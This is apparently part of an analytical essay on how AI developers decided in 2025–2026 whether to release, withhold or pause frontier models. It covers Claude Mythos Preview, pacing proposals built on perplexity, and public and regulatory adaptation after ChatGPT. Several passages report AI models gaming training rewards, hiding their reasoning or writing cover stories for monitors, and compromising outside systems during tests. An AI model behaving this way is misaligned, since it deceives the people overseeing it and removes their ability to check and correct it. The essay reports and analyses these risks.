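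The documents mostly support the critics. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The critics had relied on remembered conversations in the case of Claude 3, but this promise was in writing. Anthropic had also warned from the start that it would revise the policy, and the board could do so after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic therefore followed its own procedure when it withdrew the promise, but the promise had given much less assurance than many people thought.

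The new version makes it harder for Anthropic to go ahead without telling the public. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report, which also covers unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. If it continues partly on the grounds that rivals are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public. But it can meet these requirements and still release the model.

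In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. A forum post that month described a training pause approved by the board, but the company's log of changes to the policy, which runs to late May, records no such pause. Anthropic's first known delay of a training run under the new policy came in November.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to the company, it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The ability came from general improvements in coding and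 reasoning, not from training Mythos specifically to hack, so other developers could expect their models to acquire it too.

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a limited release called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain important software got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had a similar tool. It planned to release models of this strength more widely once it had better safeguards.

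The scaling policy did not require any of this. Version 3.0 sets no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said that its decision did not stem from the policy. The arrangement does resemble an idea from the 2023 version, which proposed giving dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users with a legitimate need for them. Anthropic's leaders were therefore more cautious in this case than the written rules required, which gives some support to Karnofsky's preference for flexibility, though the rules also left them free to decide the other way.

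Some critics suspected that the decision was marketing, as others had with GPT-2. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Mythos was also expensive to run, so Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to offer it to everyone. Anthropic could not safely publish the details outsiders needed to check its claims, because most of the flaws were still unrepaired when it made the announcement. AISLE, a security startup, reported that much smaller open models could recognise several of the published flaws when shown the relevant code. That is easier than searching a whole operating system for them, so the result only partly undermines Anthropic's claim. Google and Microsoft, which have strong security teams and compete with Anthropic in AI, also took part, so the announcement is unlikely to have been purely a publicity stunt.

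The objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic alone chose who could first use the model to protect themselves, and most of the named partners were rich American companies that already had good security. Including the Linux Foundation helped, because businesses and governments everywhere depend on free software that volunteers maintain. But a hospital or a small software firm had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its systems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos widely and kept the productivity gains the company had measured.

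## Staff and executives argue over whether to release at all, June to December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to make the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, similarly restricted at first. By November, many employees of both companies doubted that their newest models could be safely released to the general public at all.

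### From GPT-5.6 to Astra

An executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to devise a classified test for identifying "covered frontier models", according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Developers could then volunteer to give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

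Later that month Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first, The Information reported. In a memo the next day he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He thought this was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly, and hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Officials had a say over every early customer, whereas Anthropic had picked the partners for Mythos Preview itself. Even a voluntary review can be hard to refuse, because a company that wants to sell a model widely has good reason to keep the government happy.

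In early June, Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (more than 1,200, according to press reports) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

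Dario Amodei signed the statement alongside staff, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The statement did not call for any company to delay a model, so executives could sign it and still approve launches. Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, who had the deciding vote on launching ChatGPT early and now works at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down without waiting for the government. Micah Carroll, who studies misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks would not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks.

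That month OpenAI disclosed that, during a test, unreleased models had compromised parts of the model-hosting company Hugging Face's systems. Withholding the models had not protected outsiders. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, which was not involved in the July incident. Axios reported that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also paused some of its work on models. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and argued that, with the safeguards it described, its most capable models did not require a pause.

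Staff may have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without it. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's shorter safety tests in 2025. But their departures alone are weak evidence of a quarrel over Astra.

Anthropic had also stopped some work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said at the start of September it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. Axios reported that Anthropic moved staff to security work and required each team to meet set criteria before returning to its usual job. The two companies had therefore differed more in their August statements than in their actions.

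Press reports in September said that release schedules had taken priority over staff warnings. Freedman had predicted that the length of any slowdown would depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it was for a company to verify that its models were aligned. OpenAI eventually released Astra, and by November it was offering a version called GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What employees told Axios

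*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios on 24 November, described a more basic disagreement. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The public had already seen some of what such models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

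The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is checking. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safeguards would then stop working.

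People inside and outside the companies were debating what to do:

- Companies could stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally.
- They could keep the models in-house but sell narrower products based on them, for work in fields such as business, science and mathematics.
- They could stop training new models altogether.

Some sources thought the problems were fixable and others disagreed, so the report's headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", overstates what some of them believed. Mills does not say how many employees "many" refers to. Two dozen sources are a small share of these companies' employees, and the most worried employees were probably the most willing to talk.

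But neither company denied the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits first. The companies' statements do not resolve this concern, because both left the decision to executives.

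### Whether a model is safer inside the company

Companies could realistically keep their most advanced models for internal use only. In an interview study published in 2026, half of the 20 researchers who addressed the question expected them to do so, which does not mean they approved.

The case for holding a model back is most convincing on misuse. Criminals cannot ask for help from a model they cannot reach, so the company does not need filters that withstand millions of strangers. Anthropic paused general releases in November because its misuse filters were not yet good enough. But the protection lasts only as long as the company keeps the weights secure. Anyone who steals them gets the model without any filters, and a model that nobody can buy is more tempting to steal.

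Supporters also expect internal use to reduce acceleration risk, since an unreleased model attracts less publicity. That is partly true, but companies still want to announce what their models achieve, and every rival learned what Anthropic had from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Internal use can also speed up a company's own research, as it did with Mythos Preview.

A third assumption is that the company can control a model it keeps in-house. The July incident is strong evidence against this, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff may let a model run experiments, change the company's code or help train its successor, which gives it opportunities that a public chatbot lacks. The company can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than a billion customers, and can switch the model off without upsetting anyone outside. But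 these advantages help only if the monitoring works, and the people who spoke to Mills doubted that it would.

Someone would also need to check on a company that used a model only internally. Outsiders already learn little about internal use, and the law covers it only partly. The American order of June ties the government's early access to a planned release, so the 30 days might never begin if a company never planned to release a model.

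If two or three companies kept the strongest models to themselves, they could use them to compete with businesses that had only older ones, and could decide which scientific problems deserved attention. Voters and legislators would judge AI by products well behind the frontier. These objections to withholding models are weaker if a company holds one back for a few weeks while it repairs a filter.

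Releasing narrow products would share some of the benefits. OpenAI had suggested something similar in 2025, when it wrote that it might release only the tools that a dangerous AI had made. The idea works best where people can check the results. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, whatever the goals of the model that wrote it, but nobody can verify advice on a company merger that way. Restricting customers to a few subjects also doesn't restrain the model itself.

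Keeping models internal therefore makes sense when misuse filters are weak, but it is a poor response to models that deceive the people in charge of them. If the more pessimistic employees are right, the company would have to stop making such models. Amodei says that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has benefits and authoritarian states might build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He would resume research only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

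### Pachocki's shared limits

Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed limits that would apply whether or not a company released its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested measuring every developer's progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to pass an agreed score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

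A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let *p*₁ be the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the next, and so on for *N* tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

Perplexity is the exponential of this figure, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

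OpenAI published its own log-perplexity scores for the first time. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the newest models give it at least 45%. While the scores improved by this seemingly modest amount, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

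Pachocki expected more "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a typical probability of around 50%. He admitted that he did not know what those capabilities would be and that companies might not be testing for them, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). This is an argument for using a general measure such as perplexity, which, unlike a test for hacking ability, may give some warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Pachocki also thought that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (Reuters, 2026).

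Publishing the scores partly answers the objection that companies hide their progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap before OpenAI's next internal model. Competitors can see this too. Pachocki acknowledged that drawback but decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing.

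### What perplexity misses

Companies cannot compare their scores directly because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score. If two models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 990 for both, a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.99 and one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.76. The lower score would look better than those of OpenAI's published models. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard.

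A more serious problem is that the score covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's models barely improved by this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from training done after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared the perplexity, release dates and scores on an index of general capability of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. So about 52% of the usual progress (plausibly 35% to 75%) continued without better prediction.

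Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models. If it does, a cap on perplexity could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The real slowdown might be smaller, because developers under a cap would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

Companies could also manipulate their perplexity scores. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, or with an honest change in training methods that happened to raise the score.

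An overhang could also build up, because researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and could use them all at once when it ended. Somebody could steal the methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues accept this risk because the time gained at first may be worth more than the time lost later, and because developers could lift the limit gradually. They conclude that even a simple limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but they would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better methods.

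Pachocki named several of these problems himself. Stanciuc reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, and Larsen and colleagues note that he named nobody to enforce it. It is also uncertain how developers would know that it was safe to continue, and one reader of Davidmanheim's post doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was.

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He had also said that no company should let its safety depend on what rivals do. These positions are somewhat in tension, because a common limit has no effect until rivals agree to it. OpenAI's framework had also let rivals' conduct affect its safeguards since April 2025, though the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI could have shown how seriously it took the idea by adopting a provisional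 limit of its own.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Anthropic was also under pressure by then, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters when its shares began trading on 19 November, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Eleven days later, Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing, which set out the delays described below.

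| Measure | Reason given | What can continue | Estimated delay to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Training, internal use and sales of existing models | No estimate |
| Delay to full internal deployment of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Limited internal use | No estimate |
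| Pretraining of the next model put back at least six weeks, from November to January | Security of the weights, and alignment | Research, and work on existing models | A median of 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI | Research with older models | About 2 to 4 weeks, if the company keeps it up throughout takeoff |

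Some news reports combined the first and third measures into a six-week pause in releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing the release pause separately, as lasting "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". That pause has no fixed end. The six-week delay applies to a model that did not yet exist, and Amodei said he might extend it if he was not satisfied in January.

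The delay to internal deployment addresses the employees' concerns most directly because it restricts what Anthropic's own staff can do with a finished model, which withholding Mythos Preview from the public in April did not do. The pretraining delay differs from the pause Anthropic disclosed in September because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay.

The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff in recent months from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It gave staff from three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, access to its models similar to an employee's. The transfers may matter more than the six weeks, because the researchers will still be doing safety work after pretraining begins.

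Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence against executives who say that investors will not tolerate delay, since it was only one morning's trading in response to a long essay. Investors may have judged that a six-week delay would cost the company almost nothing.

### How the forecasters got two or three days

The delay estimates come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model also produced the earlier figures on waiting periods. The model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Lifland and his colleagues estimate the delay from a policy by comparing when a given capability arrives with and without that policy. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the possible delays vary widely, and the team reports the median.

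The median for the pretraining delay was two or three days, about 5 to 7% of the 42 days that Anthropic is waiting. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because the model assumes that other research continues. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods and improving existing models, and the postponed run can then use what they have learned.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it would apply repeatedly. The model predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming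 that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock explain that even long waits gain little because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one they are waiting for.

These figures measure only how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, and Amodei had other aims. Better security for the weights and a better alignment method would still be useful long after the six weeks had passed. But Lifland doubts short delays can be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which no company could manage alone.

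Readers of StanislavKrym's post about the essay disagreed over Anthropic's motives. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another thought a false claim would be too risky because someone inside the company would expose it.

A third reader defended Amodei's refusal to stop alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping then looks like a mistake, but Anthropic might not come first even if it continues. If its chance of coming first is 40%, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60%, or 68%, only eight points better than if it had stopped. If its presence makes the other companies hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than eight points, Anthropic would do better to stop.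 Mowshowitz makes a similar objection without the numbers. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate.

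## Whether early releases helped governments and publics adapt

In arguing for iterative deployment, OpenAI predicts that people and governments will cope better with powerful AI if they have lived with weaker versions first. By December 2026, ChatGPT had been public for four years, long enough to check that prediction.

### What counts as adapting

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking the capability and its spread as given. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can hide its staff's contact details so that fewer attacks happen, train staff to recognise the emails so that fewer attacks succeed, and keep misleading documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less. The paper calls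 these avoidance, defence and remedy. It recommends staged release because this gives society more time to identify a risk, choose a response and measure whether the response worked.

By this definition, a law that makes developers test their models is not adaptation, because it acts on the models. Altman's argument was broader, since he also wanted releases to give governments time to pass laws. A fair check of his prediction therefore covers public awareness, rules and institutions that are in operation, and defences that measurably reduce harm. Worry in an opinion poll is a sign of awareness but does not by itself reduce harm.

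Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, calls the time available to adapt an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer starts when experts can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. The first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a good home computer can often run an equivalent. Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities better and delaying their spread somewhat. She doubts that buffers will be long enough if AI advances very quickly, and she does not expect them to help much against AI that escapes human control.

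An early release can help defenders by showing them what is coming, but it also gives attackers a version of the model. Withholding a model helps defenders only if they know about it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Meta published the weights of a comparable model, Llama 3.1, 23 months later, in July 2024. Schools and banks could not prepare for GPT-4 during the first seven of those months because the public did not yet know about it.

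### Opinion before and after ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center has been asking American adults since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives these results:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
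| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so its results are not strictly comparable with the rest. The December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, before most Americans had tried it. Concern rose by 14 points over the next eight months, far more than sampling error could explain (the margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points). Those months also brought hostile replies from Bing's chatbot, the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a pause in training, so ChatGPT was probably the main cause but not the only one.

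Many of the people who became worried had probably never used a chatbot. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Yet Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among people aged 65 and over rose from 45% to 61%, a slightly larger rise than among adults under 30. Older people use ChatGPT much less than younger ones, so news coverage and conversation must have contributed a lot to the rise in their concern.

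The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, surveyed 1,232 American adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023 and 1,099 in late 2024 for a similar series called AIMS. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences, rose from 58% to 62% to 66%. With samples of this size, a four-point rise is at the edge of what chance could produce, but the eight-point rise overall is well beyond it.

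Wording also affects such answers. In 2023, 71% of respondents supported regulation that slows AI down, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it, according to Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people seem to agree with whichever version they are shown.

Public alarm about AI also does not show that people were well informed. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the AIMS survey results, reports that in 2023, 10% of Americans thought ChatGPT was sentient and the median respondent expected AI with "general intelligence" within two years.

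The 2026 polls show that people remain worried and want the government to act. In a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents thought it was developing too fast, though the questions were not identical. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But in February, 67% told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

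Overall, there is little sign that people got used to AI and stopped worrying, as critics of gradual release had feared. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while concern about AI stayed about the same. Over those three years, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users want more regulation.

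Another result could be a sign that people worry less about AI as they get used to it. Pauketat and colleagues repeated their 2024 survey on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. In that sample, 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. The Prolific sample saw less risk in AI, and only 57% supported the ban on sentient AI. However, the two samples also differed in education, politics and religion, and Pauketat and colleagues could not reliably attribute the gap to experience with AI.

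### From launch to law

ChatGPT shaped the European Union's AI law and made it more urgent, but the EU was already writing the law when ChatGPT came out. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Member states began adding some later that year and agreed on their version six days after ChatGPT's launch. The European Parliament then wrote much more detailed duties for developers of such models, and negotiators settled the final text in December 2023. The law requires developers to document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce severe risks.

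In the United States, Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

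Months are counted here from 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched.

| Action | Took effect | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's temporary order against ChatGPT, under existing privacy law | March 2023 | 4 |
| China's interim rules on generative AI | August 2023 | 8 |
| Biden's executive order (revoked in January 2025) | October 2023 | 11 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 |
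| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 |
| The Commission's power to enforce the EU rules on those models | August 2026 | 44 |
| A US federal law on frontier models | Not passed by early December 2026 | More than 48 |

Regulators with existing powers acted within months, while new legislation in Europe and America took about three years or more. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Three years is fast by that standard but slow compared with the pace of AI. Llama 3.1 had made GPT-4's abilities openly available more than a year before the EU's rules began to apply, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after they did. The rules still matter because they also cover later models.

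California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a less strict bill, the next year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws too. He says Anthropic supported disclosure first because developers could not specify the dangers well enough in 2023 and 2024 to justify stricter rules. He now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and he considers policymakers' early steps "at least a year out of step" with the technology. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the major bills to regulate frontier models.

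The longest-lasting American and British institutions to come out of 2023 are probably the AI safety institutes, the testing bodies that both governments announced that November. In May 2024 Bernardi and colleagues noted that the British institute had not been given frontier models before their release, but by the end of that year the two institutes had jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025 but kept the testers. This testing capacity survived a change of president, unlike Biden's reporting rules, but it still depends largely on companies' cooperation.

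### How schools coped

Schools had no warning of ChatGPT. New York City's school system blocked it in January 2023 and lifted the block in May. RAND surveys found that 23% of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023 and 48% by autumn 2024. High-poverty districts were slower to train teachers, with 39% having done so by autumn 2024, compared with 67% of low-poverty districts.

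Fears of an immediate rise in cheating seem to have been exaggerated. Stanford researchers who had surveyed high-school students for years found that 60% to 70% admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month, both before and after ChatGPT's release. These figures do not rule out a change in how students cheated or in how much work they avoided.

Detecting AI-written work proved difficult. OpenAI published a detector in January 2023 that caught only 26% of AI-written text, and withdrew it six months later. Researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted answers by GPT-4 to their own psychology exams. Markers missed 94% of them and usually gave them higher grades than real students' work. Universities could respond by moving exams back into supervised rooms, which works whichever model a student uses.

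Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, they did 17% worse than the students who had practised without it. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, improved practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam.

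This is a good example of a practical defence with a measured result, and researchers found it within a year of ChatGPT's launch. They needed GPT-4 and a thousand students but not a worldwide release, so OpenAI could have arranged the same experiment while it was keeping GPT-4 private. But it would have had to know that homework was a problem worth testing, which public use made obvious within weeks.

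### The response to Mythos Preview

US officials reacted almost at once to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about it. Five chief executives attended the private briefing, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the meeting was meant to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

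The following week, Mythos came up repeatedly at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported "far more questions than answers". On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. By comparison, Biden's AI order came 11 months after ChatGPT's release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats Trump's order as a sharp change of direction.

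Amodei thinks Mythos Preview made policymakers take AI seriously after years of chatbots had failed to. He writes that AI used to look to them like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency, which made it hard to persuade them to do more than leave companies alone. Amodei has an interest in stressing the importance of his own company's model, but the dates support him. Mythos also gave officials something specific to act on, because companies such as Microsoft could check the flaws it had found.

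The federal response was fast but not well organised. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, report that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it to protect their networks. This was in June, two months into what Toner would call the adaptation buffer. That month the government also issued a directive to halt foreign use of Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, takes the directive as evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation.

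Secrecy made the new review process hard to judge. Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) that the voluntary review gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. But by October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Officials had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Tucker (2026) had described the same secrecy in August in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to relying on faith in institutions, rather than verifiable evidence, when accepting high-stakes AI outputs.

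### Whether briefings could have replaced releases

The Mythos episode suggests that a private demonstration of a specific danger can prompt officials to act at least as quickly as a public launch. But those officials already had more than three years of experience with ChatGPT. Without it, they might have dismissed the warning as publicity, as some researchers dismissed the warning about GPT-2. The Mythos warning also came with much better evidence than the GPT-2 warning, so it is impossible to say how much the earlier releases contributed.

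China's rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch, although OpenAI did not offer the chatbot there. Chinese regulators could watch its use abroad and see domestic companies rushing to copy it. A government can therefore adapt to a product its own citizens cannot officially use, though in this case a company had still released the product elsewhere.

Demonstrations seem to have influenced Biden too. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard how convincingly software could clone a voice. Reed said a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries before he signed the 2023 order. Staff could have shown him the fake images and voice cloning without a public release, but widely available tools made such examples easier to produce and harder to dismiss.

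Briefings are a much weaker substitute for release when the aim is to help the public adapt. Pew's 14-point rise came from a release that millions of people could try, describe and argue about. Private demonstrations also let a company choose what officials see, while anyone could test ChatGPT and publish its mistakes. A company could get some of the same benefit by publishing demonstrations and giving independent researchers access, but Sutskever's argument for showing people working AI applies to voters as well as ministers.

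### Lobbying and harm

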